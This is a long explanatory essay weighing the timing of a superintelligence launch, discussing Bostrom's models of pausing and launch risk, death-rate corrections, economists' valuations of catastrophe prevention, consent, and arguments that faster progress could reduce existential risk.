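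He supposes that safety work removes danger at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years and 2% a year after that. At these assumed rates, pausing for 1.3 years would remove nearly half of the remaining danger, while another five years at the 5% rate would remove less than a quarter of what was left.

In one case, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety work removes 5% of it a year until AGI arrives. (Like the last row of the table above, these models include discounting, better lives and diminishing returns.) The risk is down to 39% when AGI arrives. It falls to 27% in the first 3.6 months of the pause and to 20% over the following year. Safety progress then slows to 5% a year, and it's best to launch. Many of Bostrom's pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because he assumes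 that progress slows at those points.

If the time until AGI can also change, shortening it is often best. In the same case, the best plan would be to skip all five years of Phase 1, if that were possible, and then still pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be 26% instead of 20%, but AGI would launch five years sooner. With a starting risk of 80%, the five years of early safety work are worth keeping, and so is a pause of 2.2 years. If AGI would otherwise take twenty years, some acceleration is worthwhile at every starting risk Bostrom considers, even 99%.

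He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ship can cross open water quickly but should slow down near the dock, where small corrections matter most. Similarly, he suggests, humanity should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down once it has a system to study, before putting it into full use.

This advice assumes that safety progress will surge when AGI arrives and that whoever has the system will be able to pause and use that progress. If either assumption is wrong, hurrying through Phase 1 makes the launch earlier but riskier, without the quick safety gains that were supposed to compensate. The model also assumes that going faster sacrifices only the safety work that would have been done in the skipped years and doesn't make the system more dangerous. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a badly run pause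 could backfire. Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

The death rate may also change once AGI is close. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because new weapons or a major war could kill many people quickly, whereas new medicines have to go through trials and then reach billions of patients. If the death rate rose, more people would die during a long pause. Fewer would die if a treatment for ageing arrived without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait fifty years for superintelligence with about the same risk of dying as they now face over ten years.

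### Letting tests decide

A fixed launch date also can't change as researchers learn more. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when AGI arrives. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the danger, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe will usually pass.

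A single test of this kind is informative but far from decisive. The average of the seven risks starts at 50% and falls to 40% by the first test. Passing that test lowers the estimate to about 24%, while failing it raises the estimate to about 64%. Several failures in a row are good evidence that a system is very dangerous, but the tests are a poor way to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed date. In the case where AGI is five years away and early safety work removes 5% of the danger a year, the best plan without tests is a fixed pause of 1.3 years, with an average risk of 20.2%. With tests, the pause averages 3.2 years and the average risk falls to 17.3%. In another case, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk, because people no longer have to hold back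 systems that keep passing.

By Bostrom's measure, tests improve the expected outcome by less than 4% in every case he tries. He says this is partly because he made the tests infrequent and insensitive. Better tests would presumably be worth more, provided the people in charge were willing to act on a failure.

### Do 2.5% of people die each year?

All these models start from a yearly risk of death of 1/40, or 2.5%. The same paper reports 170,000 deaths a day, which amounts to only about 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people each year. Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things.

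A constant 2.5% annual risk of death gives people an average of 40 years to live, but real people's risk rises with age. Most people alive today are fairly young and unlikely to die soon, so a population can have 40 years left on average while losing far less than 2.5% of its members this year. Assuming a constant risk doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends only on total life expectancy. It matters a lot for timing, because the harm from waiting one more year depends on how many people die in that year.

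What follows is our own calculation, not Bostrom's. In the basic model with 10% safety progress, putting the actual death rate into the formula gives:

(0.0076 − 0.0007) / (0.0076 + 0.105) ≈ 6%

Today's acceptable risk is therefore about 6%, not 19%, and it rises as the people now alive grow older. If their death rate starts at 0.76% and grows by a little under 4% a year, their average remaining life is still 40 years, as Bostrom assumes, and half of them die within 40 years. The best delays then become considerably longer.

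| Starting risk | Best delay with a constant 2.5% death rate | Best delay with a death rate that starts at 0.76% and rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | about 3 years |
| 20% | 8 months | about 8 years |
| 50% | 9 years | about 15 years |

The correction is smaller if we also include impatience and better lives. With a 3% discount rate and life after launch twice as good, today's acceptable risk falls from 25% to about 16%, and the best delay from a starting risk of 50% rises from about seven years to ten. In this version, much of the hurry comes from wanting a better life sooner, and less of it comes from the death rate.

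The two-phase models use the same 2.5% death rate, so their pauses are probably too short as well. Bostrom's tables roughly indicate how much. With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50%, he also tries a death rate that drops to 0.07% when AGI arrives, and the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. The true death rate lies between these two rates, so the best pause in this case should be between 1.3 and 6.3 years.

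However, the acceptable risk rises with time only if we keep counting the same ageing group of people. Babies are born every year, so a government that reconsidered the question each year on behalf of everyone then alive would always represent a fairly young population. If the overall death rate stayed at 0.76%, the acceptable risk would stay at about 6%. Starting from a risk of 50%, such a government would launch after about twenty years, although the people alive at the start would have preferred fifteen. Bostrom mentions a similar danger in a footnote, that new decision-makers keep finding their own reasons for delay.

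The case for speed still holds with the corrected figures. Someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a transition risk that would be far too high on the impersonal view, and should rarely want to wait more than a couple of decades. But the claim that delays of a few months are often enough depends partly on assuming a death rate more than three times the real one.

### Old and young, rich and poor

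An average over everyone alive hides large differences between individuals. The same formula works for one person, again assuming 10% safety progress and no change in the quality of life. Someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should accept a transition risk of up to 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, the same as Bostrom expects after a successful launch. That person's limit is zero because they lose nothing by waiting another year, and they should take the gamble later in life, after safety work has reduced the danger.

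How much risk a person should accept also depends on how good their life is now. With the constant 2.5% death rate and 3% discounting, someone who expects life to become ten times as good should accept a risk of up to 32%, compared with 15% for someone who expects only to live longer. Other things equal, people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should therefore want superintelligence sooner than those who are young and comfortable. Their stated opinions may not follow this pattern, since they may disagree about how dangerous AI is or care about things other than their own prospects.

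Many people alive today care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, but they might also accept an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out.

Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, an approach called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the worse off have less to lose, more to gain and, if they are old or ill, less time to wait for better odds. People in poor countries also have less time to wait on average, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in the average years that living people have left is much smaller, but it still favours rich countries.

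It is less clear who counts as worse off when the benefit is life itself. It could be the old, who have fewer years left, or the young, who have lived fewer. Giving extra weight to the old favors an earlier launch, and giving it to the young favors a later one. Bostrom uses an example to reject the idea that having lived fewer years makes someone worse off. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

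He prefers to count a person's total lifespan, past and future together. In rich countries, this again favours speed, because people around 80 can expect the shortest total lives. Younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress, and the very oldest have already lived a long time. In poor countries the effect is unclear, because high infant mortality gives newborns short expected lives.

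His conclusion would change most if extra years added little to a human life after about seventy. Dying at 30 would still be a tragedy, but living to 700 would be hardly better than living to 70. Much of the value of a successful launch would disappear. The best launch date would be significantly later, because the old would have little to gain from extra years while the young would still risk losing a normal lifespan.

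Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with its present miseries. People may see little value in more years of pain, loneliness and declining health, but superintelligence is supposed to restore them to youthful vigour. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people want to go on living long after seventy, even when they are ill. It is much weaker evidence of how they would value their eighth century, on which the 1,400-year figure depends.

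## The case for safety on behalf of people alive today

Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so even people who care nothing about later generations have a strong reason to prevent it. Bostrom weighs that reason against the benefits of an early launch in his timing models. Economists usually measure its strength in money instead, by asking how much a society should pay to make a catastrophe slightly less likely.

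### What prevention is worth to the living

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) gives a rough first estimate. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. Sudden extinction would have taken an average of about 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, which is about one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would reduce that year's risk by one-hundredth, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million.

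One-millionth of 247 billion life-years is about 250,000, so each life-year would cost about $4,000. Lewis's model uses ranges instead of single figures and gives a higher average of $9,200, because cases in which the money achieves little raise the average. Its estimates range from $1,500 to $26,000.

Bednets are a far cheaper way to save years of life than preventing extinction. If $4,000 saves a child who then lives another fifty years, each year of life costs $80. Lewis concluded that, on a person-affecting view, preventing extinction probably isn't the best use of money, but that it compares well with what rich countries pay for extra health care.

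His result changes in proportion to his guesses about the risk. If the risk were 10% a century and money reduced it just as easily, saving a life-year would cost a tenth as much. He also left out the possibility of very long lives. Even a 10% chance that survivors would live for 1,400 years would make extinction about five times worse for people alive today. But if most of the risk is decades away, preventing it is worth less to them, because many will have died by then.

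In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method US agencies use for road safety and pollution, which starts from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*.

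Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to get about a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century. That implies the average American has a 1% chance of dying in one within the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a ten-year programme of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion, of which AI would take at most about $10 billion. They expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

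- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans who are already alive. Their share of the benefits is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, and we use less cautious assumptions about the value of lives and the discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

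The reduction in risk is the least secure number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. The true reduction could be somewhat smaller, though, and the programme would still break even. Counting only living Americans, it needs a reduction of about 0.08 points on the cautious values and 0.03 points on the less cautious ones.

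This argument supports spending more on safety, but only up to a point. Shulman and Thornley argue that voters would reject a policy that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, because it could require higher taxes, less medical care and rules that kept life-extending technology from people who need it. They think policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would provide almost as much safety without those burdens.

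### Why great wealth is worth little risk

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk we should accept in return for faster economic growth. His answer depends on how much better life becomes as people get richer. He uses a standard formula for the value of a year of life, in which *c* is what a person consumes and being dead has a value of zero:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

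The curvature parameter *γ* (gamma) controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*. Doubling a person's consumption then adds the same amount of value however rich they are, and there is no limit to how much a year of life can be worth. If *γ* is greater than 1, the gains shrink so quickly that a year of life can never be worth more than *ū*.

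Jones bases *ū* on the value US policymakers place on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. If we count that consumption as 1 and *γ* is 2, a year of life today is worth 6 and *ū* is 7. Infinite wealth would therefore make life only one-sixth better. If the economy would otherwise never grow, that gain would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, or 14%. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, which halves the limit to 7%.

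In his simplest model, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If *γ* is 1, people should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't run it at all, even if *γ* is 1.

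In his second model, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts AI. Without AI, 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting for different effects of AI on growth and on that death rate.

| Curvature (*γ*) | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth, same death rate | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
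| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, halving the death rate matters far more than becoming infinitely rich, because extra consumption quickly loses its value while an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, so with a 1% death rate, a person's remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005) ≈ 67 years, which justifies a 25% risk by itself. Someone who didn't discount the future would accept up to about 50%, because their life expectancy would double.

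Jones includes people born later in his total only by subtracting the birth rate from the discount rate. The same limits therefore apply if we count only people alive now and discount their future at 1% a year.

How cautious should this make the living? That depends mainly on whether AI would lengthen their lives. If we put Bostrom's death rate after launch, 0.07% a year, into Jones's formula with *γ* at 2, the limit rises to about 50%. Jones also bases his figures on the average American. Someone who consumes half as much has a life worth 5 on the same scale, so infinite wealth offers a larger gain, and the limit without longer lives doubles to about 14%. Most people in the world consume less than that. (These extensions are our own calculations.)

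Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider a planner who acts for humanity over an unlimited future, and an AI that raises growth to 30% a year without lengthening anyone's life. With *γ* at 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%.

That figure depends heavily on how they measure consumption. They express it as a multiple of the bare minimum needed to survive, and they treat life at that minimum as having no value. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, a level at which they have almost nothing to gain from growth. If people consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%, much closer to Jones's.

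Growiec and Prettner also estimate what people would pay to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. Even with *γ* at 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of everyone's consumption, every year forever. The figure is so high because consumption in their model grows by 30% a year, so giving up that much sets people back only about seven years.

### How much to spend on AI safety

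Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per head.

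In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If future generations are given no weight, the optimal spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, still giving no weight to future generations. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly because the risk in those simulations was small or hard to reduce. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, the recommended spending in the main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

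The Australian minister Andrew Leigh has already used these numbers in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), to argue that large spending is justified even if the unborn are given no weight.

However, the recommendations are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000 and, in his example, lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to measure the value of a life in years of income but the spending in decades of income.

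If we measure both in years, the best amount to spend in the main example is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. So self-interest can justify very large spending, but only for people who think the risk is at least a few percent.

A much smaller budget might be worthwhile even at a 1% risk. Jones's model assumes that the first billion dollars is barely more effective than the hundredth, but if good projects lack money, the first billion could do much more. According to a figure that Growiec and Prettner cite, the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

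Spending on safety is also easier to justify to living people than delay, because nobody has to wait longer for a cure. It may even shorten the wait, since in Bostrom's basic model faster safety progress can allow an earlier launch at a lower risk.

However, a greater risk of extinction can weaken people's incentive to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, because someone who may not be alive in twenty years has less reason to make sacrifices now for benefits that would arrive then.

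### Who has to agree

Economists can estimate what a risk is worth to people without asking whether those people agree to take it. Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper on timing. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which even he finds excessive. But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds it.

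He expects the average person to find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, but it presents a problem for anyone who says that most people would benefit from the gamble. If people reject it, going ahead for their own good is paternalistic and risks everyone's life.

Bostrom answered a similar objection from a reader who thought his comparison with risky surgery ignored the patient's wishes. He replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision but may still want someone to work out the odds. Similarly, we can study how a launch would affect people without settling who should decide. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it may be more useful to ask how people should try to influence it.

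This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer the demand for consent. A surgeon operates only on a patient who has agreed, whereas a launch puts everyone at risk, including healthy 20-year-olds who, in Bostrom's own model, should not accept any risk yet. A majority vote would not mean that they had consented.

Delay can also be imposed on people without their consent. A young and healthy majority could vote to wait even though people who are dying want the technology now. Many people would still distinguish launching a dangerous system, which may kill people who would otherwise have lived, from waiting, which lets people die of diseases they already have. But the argument from consent favours safety only if we accept that distinction or if most people want to wait.

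### Do living people care whether humanity continues?

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports work on AI safety, made a different objection in an online discussion with Bostrom. He argued that living people care about the future of humanity, so counting only their own years of good life misrepresents their interests. Habryka is confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Governments also plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste.

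Bostrom replied that governments mostly serve their current citizens. They rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and they care relatively little even about living foreigners. They spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate, and by borrowing they may leave future generations worse off overall. He added that his earlier papers took the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it.

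Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but he objected that Bostrom's paper assumes they don't care at all. Bostrom had already conceded that people may want the world not to end, but he said this would need a separate analysis, which he left for later.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who took Bostrom's side, questioned how much people care about humanity's future. He argued that people are having fewer children than ever, that political debates are nearly always about the living, and that emissions have kept rising through decades of argument about the climate. He accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but said it would have to be very strong to outweigh their concern about getting Alzheimer's or their parents dying.

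This evidence is weaker than it looks. A couple can decide not to have children and still be horrified by the thought of nobody having any. Low spending on prevention doesn't prove indifference either, because people who care deeply about survival could still spend too little on it. As the Australian Treasury lecture explains, every country benefits when one country makes extinction less likely, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

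Barnett also cited a 2019 study in which Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most participants thought that going from peace to the 80% catastrophe was worse than going from the 80% catastrophe to extinction. When asked in the simplest way, people don't seem to find extinction uniquely bad.

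But more people found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, or described everyone becoming infertile and nobody dying early. Most did so when told that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. This case is closest to the choice about superintelligence, because supporters of an early launch expect a wonderful future if it succeeds. The study suggests that people care more about humanity's future when they think about it, which gives both Barnett and Habryka some support.

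Barnett is right that the strength of the concern matters. Suppose a person values humanity's survival, apart from their own, as much as a given number of extra years of life. We added this value to Bostrom's basic model, assumed that safety work removes 10% of the danger each year, and calculated the following limits.

| What humanity's survival is worth to a living person | Acceptable risk at launch |
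|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| 40 years of their own life | 18% |
| 1,400 years of their own life | 10% |
| 14,000 years of their own life | 2% |

Mild concern for humanity makes almost no difference to how much risk a person would accept, because people in Bostrom's model stand to live so long. Someone who cares as much about humanity as about their own 1,400 years would accept roughly half the risk they otherwise would, and only someone who cares far more would come close to the impersonal answer. Concern for humanity matters more if success would bring shorter lives, because people then have less to gain personally.

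### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. A footnote in his paper says that the risk can also mean the share of people who die. A participant in an online discussion took this literally and asked about a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% a life of 1,400 years.

By life expectancy, this is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Yet nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, and choosing the victims at random or keeping families together would hardly make it acceptable. The commenter argued that the gamble is even worse, because it will probably leave nobody alive, whereas the certain killing leaves survivors who can rebuild. So anyone who rejects the killing should also reject the gamble.

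The argument doesn't depend on the 97% figure. If the danger starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of it a year, the best time to launch under the basic model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. By the same reasoning, launching then is no better than a plan to kill about a third of humanity.

Bostrom gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. First, killing a random group of people may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally bad. Second, random selection gives everyone the same chance but leads to extremely unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equality of outcomes.

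The appeal to equality explains part of our reaction, since everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. The difference between killing and allowing progress is less convincing here, because the people who launch a system know the risk and choose to start it. It matters somewhat that they don't intend anyone's death, but they are doing more than letting events happen.

In his model, Jones treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people see the two differently and that this could justify accepting less risk.

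### Which objections belong to the living

A person-affecting view can accommodate an objection only if some particular person could make it on their own behalf. Someone who never agreed to the launch or who dies in it could make one. We could add rights to the view to protect these people, but then adding up everyone's life-years would no longer be enough to judge the launch.

A person-affecting view can also accommodate Habryka's objection. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that if a living person strongly wants humanity to survive, a person-affecting view that respects people's goals should count that wish. Bostrom's models leave it out because they mostly count wellbeing. But the wish would count only as much as living people care about it, and it would have to be weighed against their wish to see their parents live.

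The argument that the gamble is worse than certain killing depends on the descendants whom the survivors could have. If no living person cared about those descendants, nobody would have a complaint if they never existed. Another of Habryka's arguments also depends on people who did not yet exist. He says that if earlier generations had followed the reasoning in Bostrom's paper, they would have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. We are glad they didn't, but on the narrow view our absence would have harmed no one. Anyone who thinks it would still have been a terrible loss is giving some weight to the impersonal view.

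## The impersonal case for faster progress

Caring about humanity's whole future doesn't always lead people to put safety first. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) that we should discount the wellbeing of future people very little, and that the best thing we can do for them is keep the economy growing. His measure of growth, "Wealth Plus", includes leisure, unpaid work at home and a healthy environment as well as ordinary income. He wants the highest rate of growth that can last, within limits set by human rights.

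The argument depends on compound growth. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century, and one that grows by 3% is about 19 times as large. To someone who hardly discounts the future, few benefits today could matter as much as that difference.

But growth can't compound forever. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If growth eventually levels off, growing faster now mostly means reaching the same level sooner. A century of growth at 3% instead of 2% would put humanity about 49 years ahead of where it would otherwise be. By the break-even formula for delay, those 49 years are worth only about a one-in-20-million improvement in the chance of survival if the future lasts a billion years, but about five percentage points if it lasts a thousand. Compounding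 therefore supports speed over safety only for someone who expects a fairly short future.

Cowen's rule partly allows for this, because growth that destroyed civilisation would not be sustainable. A better argument for speed is that progress makes humanity safer. *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, took up this idea and recommended an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The simplest version of the argument requires no economics, only the fact that waiting can be dangerous.

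### When to stop waiting

In Damon Binder's 2021 timing model, the only goal is to get humanity to a safe future. Before superintelligence is launched, humanity faces a background existential risk of *b* a year. The launch either causes extinction or makes humanity permanently safe. Safety work reduces the transition risk, *p*, at a continuous rate *r*.

Suppose the transition risk is 20%, background existential risk is 1% a year, and a year of safety work removes 10% of the transition risk. Waiting another year lowers the transition risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. There is also a 1% chance that humanity won't survive the year and will lose its 80% chance of a successful launch, which is a loss of 0.8 points. It's better to wait. As the transition risk falls, each further year removes less of it, while a catastrophe during the wait would destroy a better chance of success. In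 general:

Chance of reaching safety after waiting *t* years = e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*), where *p* = starting risk × e^(−*rt*)

This chance is highest when the gain from a little more waiting equals the loss:

*r* × *p* = *b* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = *b* / (*b* + *r*)

Under Binder's rule, humanity should wait until the transition risk falls to *b*/(*b* + *r*) and then launch. In the example, *r* is about 0.105, so the acceptable risk is 0.01/0.115, or about 8.7%.

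The rule has two surprising consequences. First, if safety work achieves nothing, humanity should accept any transition risk short of certain extinction, because a constant background risk will eventually destroy it anyway. Even at a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is only 37%. Second, a safety breakthrough doesn't necessarily make the launch safer. If safety work cuts the transition risk by 10% a year, a discovery that suddenly halved the risk would bring the best launch date forward by about 6.6 years, but the risk at launch would stay the same unless the discovery immediately lowered it below the limit.

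Binder's assumption that success brings permanent safety also matters. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could help people avoid wars and defend themselves against new bioweapons, but it might remove only some of the danger. Suppose we want civilisation to last as long as possible on average. We calculate that if a successful launch cut background existential risk from 1% a year to 0.5% instead of zero, the acceptable transition risk would fall from 8.7% to 4.3%. If the launch left background risk unchanged, there would be no reason to accept any transition risk for the sake of survival.

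### How dangerous is the present?

Natural disasters contribute very little to background existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that such disasters threaten humanity with extinction less than once in 870,000 years. Nearly all the rest of the risk comes from human activity, and the evidence about its size is poor. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern made familiar, but nobody can check it against a record of past extinctions.

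In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom judged the danger of remaining without advanced AI to be low compared with the danger of the transition to it. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* report an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We can detect about 10²² stars but see no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so at least one step towards becoming such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something probably destroys civilisations at about our stage. It probably isn't a superintelligence that takes over and spreads through space, because we would be able to see that too. So perhaps we should worry more about other dangers, including ones we haven't thought of.

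This is weak evidence for a high background risk, because the hard step may be behind us, for instance if life itself almost never begins. As one reader replied, the known dangers don't seem nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which is a reason to think the hard step is behind us. An AI could also destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet.

### Passing through danger more quickly

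Binder's model treats background existential risk as constant, but technology can change it. In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. For example, a world that can engineer pathogens but can't quickly detect an outbreak is more dangerous than one that can do both. Humanity passes through each level of technology in turn, and faster progress means spending less time at each.

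Suppose the next three stages carry yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 0.1%, after which the world is safe. (The numbers are ours.) If each stage lasts 50 years, humanity has a 55% chance of surviving all three. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 74%.

Faster progress would make the world more dangerous for a while. Thirty years from now, the faster world would face a 1% yearly risk, while the slower one would still face 0.1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in slides about their paper that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down, even when concern for the long term is a reason to speed up. This reverses the usual assumption that impatient people want speed and patient people want safety.

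In this model, speeding up all technology either makes humanity more likely to survive or makes no difference. It helps if the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed.

Stopping progress, on the other hand, guarantees an eventual catastrophe because it makes the current danger permanent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live again through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century. If humanity repeated that century enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

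These results concern the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, not its timing. Even if a catastrophe is unavoidable, slower progress can still be worthwhile because it can delay it. A civilisation that stayed at a level of technology with a yearly risk of one in 10,000 would last 10,000 years on average, whereas one that moved quickly to a level with a permanent yearly risk of 1% would last about a century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way.

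### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why the risk should ever fall. Aschenbrenner argues that people will pay more for safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have a better future to protect. Growth would then create the danger at first and later reduce it by making people willing to deal with it. Economists call this rise and fall as a society gets richer a *Kuznets curve*, and pollution is a familiar example.

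Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this with an imaginary planner who can reduce the yearly risk by giving up some consumption. The planner might ban a dangerous production process or pay for better detection of pandemics. The yearly risk is:

Yearly risk = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they spent nothing on safety, and *x* is the share they actually consume. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling *A* doubles the risk if *x* stays the same, but halving *x* cuts the risk to a quarter. So a society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the risk.

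Whether a planner would choose enough safety depends on γ, the parameter that controls how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, as many economic estimates suggest, the yearly risk eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is 1 or lower, people keep finding extra consumption too valuable to give up, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future; in the main example, wellbeing counts for 2% less with each year of delay.

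That example begins in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The yearly risk reaches 0.1% by about the present and starts to fall roughly 25 years from now. In the example, humanity's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. If technology suddenly advanced by ten years, humanity would skip about 1.1 percentage points of accumulated risk, and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 points.

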